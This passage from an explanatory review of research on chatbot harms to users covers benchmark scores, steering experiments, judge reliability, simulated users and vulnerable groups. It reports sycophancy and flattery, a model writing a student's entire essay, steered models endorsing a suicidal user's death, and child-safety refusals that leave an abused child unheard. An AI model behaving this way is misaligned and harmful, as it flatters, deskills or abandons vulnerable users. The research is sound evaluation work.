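| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% |
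| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% |

The best and worst models are 16 points apart on desirable behaviour and 39 points apart on harmful behaviour, so a user's choice of model may matter most for the harms. The difference between the two columns is less informative. They cover different behaviours, and the researchers may have chosen harder tests for the second, so the difference doesn't establish that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm.

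Results were best for privacy and security and worst for learning and skills, where models avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one case, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, mainly to make the work quicker and more specific. When the student pressed, it wrote the thesis, the outline and then the entire essay, which it described as "ready to paste in". It later followed its rule against fabrication and refused to invent citations, but it had already done all the thinking the assignment was meant to make the student do.

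Models avoided harmful behaviour 2.7 percentage points more often with teenage personas than with adult ones, and showed desirable behaviour about equally often. But with teenage personas they were 26.7 points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without claiming personal affection or exclusive availability. These two gaps deserve follow-up but are weak evidence so far. Each compares 30 teen conversations with 30 adult ones, so 26.7 points amounts to eight conversations, and among 809 metrics some gaps of this size would appear by chance.

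None of these percentages estimates how often models behave badly in ordinary use. Reviewers on the team looked at 86 of the conversations and judged that the simulated user put the model under significant or extreme pressure in 61 of them. Real users mostly don't apply that much pressure. This difference explains how models can fail nearly half of the harm tests here while severe disempowerment potential appears in fewer than one in a thousand real conversations with Claude.

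A very low score can also mean that something is wrong with the metric. On seven metrics about intruding on a user's planning, all ten models failed in all 420 conversations. The researchers want to re-examine the definitions and the judge's verdicts before attributing the failures to the models, which seems right.

### Making a model worse on purpose

ImpactBench's researchers had to push models to see them fail. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, altered the models instead. They reasoned that a real harmful relationship with a chatbot may take months to develop, which is too long to reproduce in a laboratory. They used steering, the technique behind the four-week trial of warm and cold models, to shift three small open models towards as many as eight harmful traits at once, one of which was treating a suicidal user's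 death as settled.

For each trait, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it gave answers that showed the trait and answers that didn't, and used the average difference between the two as a steering vector. Adding even one such vector at full strength could make the model incoherent, so they kept only the part of each vector that lay along directions the model's activity normally takes. The resulting "Dark" models could still hold a conversation.

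Chia and colleagues tested these models on about 2,000 single messages and 112 conversations of 20 turns, using messages from public collections of mental health posts. GPT-4o judged the replies. The altered models gave significantly more harmful replies than the originals. They then used the altered models to develop protective instructions. GPT-4o drafted ten, and a search program repeatedly combined and changed the ones that worked best. The final instructions significantly reduced harmful replies in long conversations.

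This spares people in distress from taking part, but the tests use existing posts instead of a simulated user. The researchers split each post into sentences and sent them one at a time, so the model's replies couldn't affect what the user wrote next. The study is therefore best seen as a test of protections on a reliably bad model. It would take a separate test to learn whether the same instructions help an ordinary model that goes wrong by itself, perhaps for other reasons.

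### Can a model mark another model's work?

ImpactBench recruited 19 outside experts to check its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which agreed with the majority of experts 83.3% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, so ImpactBench also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters got from chance towards perfect agreement. The reported kappa is 0.667. This is consistent with a chance agreement rate of 50%, since 83.3% agreement would then cover 33.3 of the remaining 50 points.

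The 83.3% figure is respectable, but it rests on little data. A majority verdict requires several raters, and several experts rated the same conversation for only four metrics, 36 conversations in all. If the figure comes from those conversations, it is 30 out of 36, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

The experts, who could choose pass, borderline or fail, also disagreed with one another. Two experts gave the same verdict only 44% of the time on whether a model had helped a learner in stages instead of handing over the answer, so no human or AI judge can agree with all of them on a question like that. They agreed 73% of the time on whether the model had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy.

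A judge can also be consistently wrong. When the researchers ran theirs three times on the same 240 conversations, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5% of cases, so its verdicts are fairly stable. But if developers have trained both the judge and the model under test to treat lavish validation as polite, the judge will pass it every time. In ImpactBench, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the models tested. It came second, just behind Terra, a model from the same family. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, came third. They may simply be good models, but the scoring is worth repeating with a judge from another company.

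Ibrahim and colleagues used judge models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and counted a behaviour only if two of the three detected it. This guards against the biases of any one company's model, but not against biases that all three share.

There is some evidence of such a tendency in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from an existing benchmark. All of them dealt with the same AI agent and then rated the experience. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. It scored the agent's human-likeness higher than the people did, by 55% of the scale's length, and also rated customers as much more likely to want to use the agent again. A model that rates chatbots as this natural and likeable is a poor choice for judging whether one has been too charming.

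### Too polite, too talkative, too well informed

Reviewers often find simulated users realistic. Crowdworkers who read conversations from the test of human-like behaviour scored the simulated user 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, a full point more than the chatbots. ImpactBench's own reviewers found 70 of 86 simulated users at least somewhat realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulated users can be believable individually but unrealistic as a group, as when a thousand simulated customers are all polite. A reviewer who reads one conversation at a time can't detect this.

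Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with real customers and with 31 simulated ones, each played by a different model. About 29% of real customers' messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15%. The simulated customers tended to give all their details up front. When the agent got something wrong, they tried another approach without complaining, whereas a person might have called the mistake ridiculous. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

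More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. On an index of resemblance to human behaviour and ratings, groups of real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers told one model how simulated customers were known to differ from real ones and asked it to adjust, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell.

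Liu and colleagues found much the same outside customer service. They took about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including mental health, and had seven simulated users attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102, made more positive remarks about the chatbot's replies, and disclosed far more about their families, their pasts and their plans. They disclosed even more when given a detailed persona. A model trained on real users' messages came closer to real behavior, although some of its training data came from the same collection as the test.

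Overdisclosure is a particular problem for tests of interaction harms. A real student may mention a skipped seminar on Monday and a bad night on Thursday without ever saying that they are lonely. A simulated student is likely to say so in the first message and name the friends they have stopped seeing. Any decent model will respond well to that, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would notice the loneliness without being told, which is the difficult part.

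### Users who know better

Sycophancy tests depend on how users react when a chatbot agrees or disagrees with them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took more than 1,700 real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. A simulated user wrote its own version of each real user's next message, and a model judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back.

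| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people argued more when the chatbot disagreed with them, but GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, argued equally often either way because it was mainly reacting to whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, a user had claimed that nothing ever really falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user continued the same line of reasoning, while Luna objected that the argument was flawed, even though it was supposed to hold that opinion. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a model judge considered false, Luna pushed back 58% of the time and real users 12%.

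This could make a chatbot look safer than it is. A delusional spiral requires a user who keeps believing something false while the chatbot reinforces it. If the simulated user drops the belief because the underlying model identifies it as false, the conversation recovers even though the chatbot did nothing to help. Instructing Luna to rely only on knowledge the user had shown reduced its objections to false endorsements, but only from 57% to 41%. Scripted pressure like ImpactBench's may keep a simulated user from dropping the belief but make it pushier than most people.

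The other models in the table did better. Sonnet and Opus reacted to disagreement about as much as people did, though they argued far too often overall. Huang tested the Claude models on only about 200 conversations. The judge was itself a model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and no person labelled the messages under Huang's definitions. Huang also didn't control which opinions the chatbot challenged, so part of the difference between challenges and endorsements may come from the topics. The comparison between real and simulated users is more reliable because both were replying to the same conversation. Huang concludes that researchers should measure how each simulator reacts before relying on it.

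### One user for everybody

A benchmark with a single simulated user gives one score, as if everyone would have the same experience. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated user's success rate was also further from the second group's, by an average of 20 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 12 for the first group. Among participants under 35, the gap was as large for Indians as for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

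A simulated user can be told to play a member of the omitted group, but it may play a caricature, and the test would then measure how a chatbot treats a stereotype. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that played people from marginalised groups exaggerated and flattened their identities.

### What six turns leave out

ImpactBench's simulated conversations stop after six turns, while the student with the companion received about 2,400 replies. The worst reality distortions in Anthropic's logs ran to 30 exchanges or more, so a six-turn test of the same model might have ended while its replies were still sensible. Researchers could make simulated conversations much longer at little expense, and ImpactBench plans to do so for the most important tests.

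Longer simulated conversations won't reveal harms that exist only in the user's life. A simulated student has no friends to lose and no life away from the service. It can write that it has stopped seeing people, but it writes this because the model predicts that such a character would, and that prediction is what the researcher wanted to test. For the same reason, a simulated user can't lose a skill or become fond of anyone. ImpactBench therefore describes its metrics as proxies, since passing a test of supporting autonomy doesn't show that a model makes anyone more autonomous.

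### Which results survive

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of people with simulated versions of themselves. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier, and had each talk to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. They then repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's earlier profile.

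The simulated participants ranked the four versions in broadly the right order. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences, and their accuracy fell well short of people's own consistency. Compared with the real participants, they raised different subjects, resembled one another more, and were more swayed by where a model appeared on the screen. Their conversations also developed differently.

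So a ranking of models is more likely to be reliable than a percentage or a prediction about an individual. The test of human-like behaviour also supports this. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed the simulated user's model and persona for some of the chatbots, the order of the main kinds of behaviour stayed the same. But when Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only which model played the customer, the success rate moved from 67% to 76%, a difference that a developer would probably announce as an improvement if it appeared between two versions of a product.

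A simulated user can rank models just as real people would and still favor the wrong qualities. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the versions that people preferred were also more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. A simulated user that reproduces human preferences perfectly will therefore reproduce people's liking for flattery, and a developer who uses it to choose between models may repeat the mistake OpenAI made with real users' thumbs-up ratings.

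Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. People can do this for a retail agent in an afternoon, but to test emotional reliance they would have to use the competing models for months, because drifting away from a friend takes about that long.

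## Whose harms do the studies miss?

A woman with an eating disorder and a man without one might ask a chatbot for the same strict diet plan and get the same reply. The plan could be dangerous only for her, but a test that looks only at the reply gives it a single score. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise evaluations for assuming a "universal" user. Researchers or online crowdworkers usually write the prompts, and the way these few people use the model stands in for how everyone else would use it.

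After the faulty update of April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". OpenAI was writing about the chatbot's personality, but people also differ in what harms them.

*Safe for Whom?* tried to measure this. The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients whose vulnerability varied with factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A model judge then rated each answer on a seven-point scale, both for a generic user and for a particular client. Answers typically scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable clients.

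Real users can explain their situation, so the researchers also added as many as five facts about the client to each question. They tried one set of facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention, and another that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap.

A model assigned these scores, and the researchers didn't formally validate them against human experts. The model may mark down almost any advice after reading about someone's debts and illness. All the professionals and users lived in the United States. The study gives stronger evidence that testers need to know about the user than it does about how much worse vulnerable people fare.

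### Age

Much of the new work on particular groups concerns teenagers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using 106 scenarios by American clinicians. When a chatbot suggested outside help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, such as agreeing or refusing to tell a parent. This let them see how much the teenager's reaction mattered.

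When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, chatbots broke the rules on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often. When she declined outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots did worse at avoiding emotional dependence.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria. The failure rate fell to 24.9% when a hidden instruction gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Failures on emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Since the instruction also told the model what to do, the experiment can't show how much knowing the user's age helped by itself.

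These tests and *ImpactBench* all used simulated teenagers. No real teenagers took part, and adults may be wrong about what helps them. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and psychologists who work with vulnerable young people. It criticises existing child safety tests for assuming, without evidence, that refusing is the right response. If a girl hints that her stepfather hits her and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss violence, she may not tell anyone else.

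Safety filters designed for adults can also miss what is bad for a child. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three versions of Llama Guard, a Meta program that screens messages, on 65 unsafe requests about schoolwork. Each version caught only about half. Two missed a request for a way to cheat on a maths test. The study was small, a language model wrote the requests, and most were about cheating, which there is little reason to block for adults.

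Single replies seem to be a poor guide to a model's safety for this age group too. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on risks to Chinese teenagers. The model that did best on single replies did not do best in longer conversations. It got negative scores in six of the ten conversations that required it to interpret a request in light of earlier turns.

Younger children get much less attention. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that about a third of those aged 4 to 17 report using generative AI daily. Yet the systematic review *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026) found a significant gap in research on children aged 2 to 6.

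### Language and dialect

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and it may not carry over to other languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small open models in 38 languages. For each prompt they prepared two replies, one that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and calculated which the model was more likely to produce. All six models favoured the agreeing reply more often in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which barely appear in their training data, than in widely used ones such as Spanish and Arabic. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones.

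A model that understood nothing would pick the agreeing reply about half the time, if both replies were equally natural sentences. Some of the gap may therefore come from models failing to understand the text rather than flattering the user. This explanation is less convincing for the worst cases, in which models favoured agreeing with harmful prompts more than 70% of the time. The models also never wrote their own replies, so the study doesn't show what a Khmer speaker would read.

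The problem looks fixable. Two of the models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose training was aimed at less common languages, were about as sycophantic in a group of languages that included Hindi and Tamil as in widely used ones.

A test translated from English can miss a lot in other languages. *EMPATH* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots in Mexican Spanish, points out that crisis services, idioms and indirect ways of expressing distress all differ from those in English. A chatbot might get full marks on a translated test even if it recommends an American hotline to someone in Oaxaca. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between how models internally represent harmful requests in low-resource languages and in English, even when the researchers had adapted the requests to the local culture.

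People who write in imperfect English may get worse help as well. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three leading models of the time gave worse answers to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the US. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) looked for the cause by translating Chinese users' writing requests into better and worse English and sending them to 34 open models. Poor organisation and vocabulary affected the style of the replies, but spelling mistakes hardly did.

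Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Going from the lowest score to the highest would therefore add about 0.4 points at most. The difference is modest in one email, but someone who relies on a chatbot for all their job applications would face it every time. The researchers tested only first replies, though, and a user might get a better one by asking again.

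Harms can differ by dialect even among native speakers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models are more toxic towards African American English than towards Standard American English. In the retail tests described earlier, Seshadri and colleagues found that an AI agent completed fewer tasks for speakers of African American English.

### State of mind and purpose

The evidence that people who are already struggling use chatbots more is stronger than the evidence that chatbots harm them more. Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. Most studies in their review surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether the mental health problems or the AI use came first. One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression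 predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

What people use a chatbot for matters too. In a study of Chinese college students, depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning. In another study, seeking emotional support from AI was associated with loneliness among young men but not among young women. A researcher who measured only hours of use would not distinguish a student who spends hours revising chemistry with a chatbot from one who spends hours on it to avoid her flatmates.

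Trials have not settled who is most at risk. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the three-week comparison with word games that found no overall effect, also examined whether lonely or troubled people were more susceptible. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned anyone to see the chatbot as human, so something else about these participants may explain the link. The three-week trial of sycophancy also looked for susceptible groups and found none.

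### When the model adapts to the user

A model can also treat two people differently because it has different information about them. It can store facts that users have told it and may infer traits from how they write. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which models' refusals of dangerous requests varied with who the user appeared to be.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. They then had five models give personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user, like the ones that memory features create, increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after invented conversations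 that had nothing to do with the user, so a long history can affect a model even when it reveals nothing about the user.

Users can increase the effect themselves. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), models faced ten turns of objections and gave way more often when these drew heavily on the user's own language and experience than when they were generic. For example, a model may agree with a user who says "as a nurse who has seen this go wrong" but not with one who says only "I disagree."

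These studies measured effects on replies, and the effects on people look smaller so far. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot had no information about some participants, a memory of earlier sessions with others, and a summary of a long questionnaire filled in by the rest. Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, but by about the same amount in all three groups. Personalisation didn't make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions either.

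The rate at which people revealed personal details rose faster over the week when the chatbot remembered them, though they didn't report being more open. By the end, participants with that version or the impersonal one had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those with the questionnaire version were as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that relies on questionnaire answers feels more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for friends. A result about one kind of personalisation may therefore not apply to another.

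Five days is very short for studying a feature whose effects should grow with use. The bigger problem is that testers usually start with a blank account, so a person who has used the same assistant for a year may get replies unlike any the developer tested.

### Who takes part

Researchers mostly study the people they can easily reach. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviewed AI tools that help people track and understand their feelings. Of about 45 studies, one covered people under 18 and one people over 60. Most recruited on university campuses, where people tend to be better than average at using software and working around a model's mistakes. This may make the tools look safer than they would be for less experienced users, but there is little direct evidence on how expertise changes the harm.

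The trials described earlier have similar limits. The three-week study of sycophancy used American adults, and the four-week study of warmth used British ones. The review *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* found that research was concentrated in the United States, the United Kingdom and parts of East Asia. Nagata and colleagues describe three Chinese studies of AI use and mental health, but two of them were of university students, so they broaden the range of countries more than the range of people studied.

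Reports of serious harm are even more lopsided. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 of them, 127 from North America and one from Africa. These numbers depend partly on who uses chatbots, who heard about the survey and who felt able to answer it, so they are weak evidence that chatbots rarely harm Africans. Recruiting on Reddit creates a similar problem, as *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) acknowledges in describing its sample as mostly Western and English-speaking.

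Even researchers who want a varied sample can struggle to get one. Seshadri and colleagues recruited for their retail tests in four countries mainly through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Too few older people were available outside the US, so participants from the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. In Nigeria, where Prolific was barely available, they relied on participants to recruit others. Each group had only about 40 people, all proficient in English.

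Broader studies are now appearing. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries about using chatbots for emotional support. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It highlights people who mention a health worry or a religious question while asking for something else, and studies of companion apps would miss these people. Both studies can show how people use chatbots, but finding out how that use affects them would still require a trial.

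### Four hundred combinations

Suppose a developer wanted a trial to cover everybody and chose ten languages, four age groups, people with and without a mental health vulnerability, and the five modes of use that Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish. That makes 10 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 400 combinations. With 200 people in each, the trial would need 80,000 participants, about 80 times as many as Akbulut and colleagues had.

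Even that would be too few to detect small effects. If the developer compared two versions of its model, each would have 100 users per combination, enough to reliably detect an effect of about *d* = 0.4. In the sycophancy trial, the effects on social satisfaction and on whom people ask for advice were half that size. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per version to detect an effect of 0.3.

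| Design | Groups | People per group | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination, 200 people each | 400 | 200 | 80,000 |
| Every combination, 380 people for each of two versions | 400 | 760 | 304,000 |
| Each person tries all five modes, 200 people per group | 80 | 200 | 16,000 |
| Six high-risk groups, 380 people for each of two versions | 6 | 760 | 4,560 |

A large AI company could pay for a study of 80,000 people. At the rates in Akbulut and colleagues' study, five days of sessions would cost about $4 million in participant payments. Recruiting the participants would be much harder. No survey panel is likely to have, for example, 200 elderly Khmer speakers with depression who want to brainstorm with a chatbot.

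Researchers don't have to fill every cell. The same person can try all five modes of use, although the effects of one may spill over into the next. Researchers can also concentrate on the groups likely to be hurt most, which cheap automated tests can help identify. If a model is far more sycophantic in Burmese than in Spanish, Burmese speakers are a sensible group to recruit. But these tests won't find a group that is hurt more than others by the same replies.

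Researchers can also pool information across groups with a multilevel model, which pulls each group's result towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small. Suppose the average effect is 0.2, but a group of 50 people shows an effect of 0.6. If true effects typically vary between groups by about 0.1, the model would estimate that group's effect at 0.24, because most of the difference is probably due to chance. With 760 people in the group, the estimate would be 0.46. This avoids many false alarms, but a small group that is badly affected will look close to average until more of its members take part.

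Researchers can also test whether an effect differs between groups before dividing people any further. If teenagers and adults react alike, there is less reason to study them separately. But these tests need a lot of data. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect has only about a 30% chance of detecting an equally large difference in effect between two halves of its participants. The sycophancy trial's failure to find susceptible groups is therefore only weak evidence that they don't exist.

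I would expect most of the useful knowledge to come from a few well-chosen groups.

### Can researchers define the harm in advance?

Researchers using any of these designs assume that they know what to measure. Cha (2026) disputes this in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*. Cha argues that audits (systematic searches for harm in a system's outputs) go wrong by defining harm outside real use, assuming that members of a group agree about it, and treating it as fixed.

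Cha gives the example of a user who enjoys a chatbot's food recommendations from their own culture but may find them reductive after learning more about stereotyping. Another person from that culture may continue to enjoy them. An auditor who labelled the recommendations harmful or harmless for the whole group would be wrong about at least one of these users. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), an English-language survey of 73 LGBTQ+ people about seeking advice from chatbots, similarly notes that different LGBTQ+ communities can have different needs.

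Cha thinks one obvious solution, letting the model learn what each person objects to, would put an unfair burden on marginalised users. They would have to keep explaining what is wrong, with no assurance that it will help, while people whose views match the model's defaults would rarely have to correct it. Marginalised users may also have to reveal more about themselves, which could lead the model to stereotype them. If they refuse, they get defaults made for the majority.

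The studies of vulnerable users make the worry about privacy more concrete. If users have to disclose personal information to be protected, those most at risk have to disclose the most. The chatbots in the *SAFE-Teen* tests did better with an instruction that included the user's age, and the judge in *Safe for Whom?* needed a detailed profile to identify the danger.

Cha wants users to be able to mark a reply as harmful when they receive it and, if they wish, explain why. To spread the work, they could also adopt, change or reject descriptions that others had written of similar problems. Taking part would be voluntary, and a community's descriptions would not be binding on its members.

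This could uncover problems that no researcher would think of, but it can't replace measures that are the same for everyone. Suppose 2% of users report harm before an update and 3% afterwards. The new model may be worse, people may have become more aware of the problem, or the company may have made the button easier to find. If each user also has their own definition of harm, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Cha acknowledges that disagreement and change over time "resist clean measurement".

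A more basic limitation is that Cha deals only with harms that users can recognise and feel bad about. The student who is happy with a companion while losing touch with friends would have nothing to report. Neither would most of the people in the disempowerment study who adopted a false belief and never regretted it. To find these harms, researchers have to decide beforehand to measure friendships or the accuracy of beliefs.

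Researchers can also specify some harms of personalisation in advance. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether models with memory defer too much to the user. A language model uses a user's profile to generate questions that contain related errors or refer to events missing from the tested model's memory. The tested model fails if it goes along with them, for example by claiming to remember a holiday the user never mentioned, even if the user likes the response.

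Cha's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is right about harms that depend on how someone interprets a reply. Researchers could use user reports to discover such harms, develop standard tests for the recurring ones, and keep measuring a few outcomes, such as loneliness and unaided performance, in every group. Paying people for their reports, as trials pay participants, would partly answer the objection about labour. It would do less to protect privacy, because a useful report about a private conversation usually reveals part of it.

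## Is research being outrun by the volume and speed of use?

Even a study that measures the right things in the right people can arrive too late, after the company has replaced the chatbot. Some researchers fear that this is becoming normal. Their argument goes like this:

1. More and more people use AI systems, and they use them more.
2. Companies change these systems every few weeks.
3. Studies of how the systems affect people take months or years.
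4. Findings therefore describe systems that people no longer use, while new ones that nobody has studied reach even more people.

### A cycle of weak evidence

In the best-known version of this argument, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University contend that companies now develop and release digital technologies faster than scientists can assess them. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner attributed her death partly to "the negative effects of online content", yet scientists are still debating whether and how such technologies harm people.

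In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Matias says that products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, and that a study can therefore be obsolete before the researchers finish it.

Orben and Matias don't think science has to be this slow. They blame a cycle in which technology companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. These scientists can't produce good causal evidence in time, so governments have little to base regulation on. Companies that face little regulation have little reason to spend more on safety research.

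They also think the lack of evidence benefits the companies. Matias compares technology executives to the oil and chemical industries, which used the slow pace of science to deflect responsibility. He says some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety research without causal evidence that they also decline to fund.

The largest AI developers do some of the research themselves, so the claim that companies leave it to others is only partly true of them. OpenAI worked with MIT on the biggest trial of ChatGPT, and Anthropic researchers led the study of disempowerment. Some of the best evidence on interaction harms has come from the industry. But nobody could have made either company take part, and both still decide who may study their logs.

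Rowe and colleagues, who collected reports of AI harms from Reddit, hold a milder view. They say research on harms tends to lag behind deployment, so people repair damage instead of preventing it. They add that users behave differently as a tool spreads into new settings. A finding can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

### How many people use chatbots

ChatGPT has the best-documented growth.

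| When | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| Late 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| August 2026 | 1 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

These are OpenAI's own counts. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reports the first two, Sharma and colleagues mention the third, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives the February figure. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* dates the first billion to August 2026, and the latest count is from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The count was still about 1.2 billion in early December, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

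ChatGPT's growth has slowed in percentage terms. Its weekly users more than quadrupled in the year to August 2025, then rose by about 70% over the next fourteen months. But if a trial was designed in March 2025 and published in September 2026, 2.4 times as many people were using ChatGPT when it was published as when it was designed.

Other chatbots are growing too. Google announced in August that its Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly users (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). But companies count users in their own ways, while the firm Sensor Tower measures every app by the same method. The News in Data compares the 900 million monthly users Google claimed in May 2026 with Sensor Tower's estimate of 662 million. Anthropic doesn't publish a total for Claude, which Sensor Tower estimated had about 245 million monthly users.

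The latest public count of ChatGPT messages is from August 2025, when Newsio reported more than 3 billion a day, or about four for each weekly user. If people still send as many each, the total is now around 5 billion a day.

People may send more messages the longer they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. OpenAI doesn't say how it treated people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then, and leaving them out would inflate the figure. The share of messages unrelated to work has also grown. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* put it at over 70% in mid-2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Many of those messages are about recipes or homework, but they also include the personal conversations in which the warning signs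 are most common.

Growth in use doesn't make a trial harder to run, because the number of volunteers a researcher needs depends on the size of the effect and hardly at all on the size of the population. A random sample of a thousand users is about as informative for a population of a billion as for one of ten million. Growth does affect who the users are. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, so last year's sample may not resemble this year's users. The larger problem is that as use grows, more people will have been using a harmful product by the time a study finds the harm.

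### Small percentages of a billion

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It had about 800 million weekly users then, so that was 560,000 people a week. The same calculation works for the company's other estimates:

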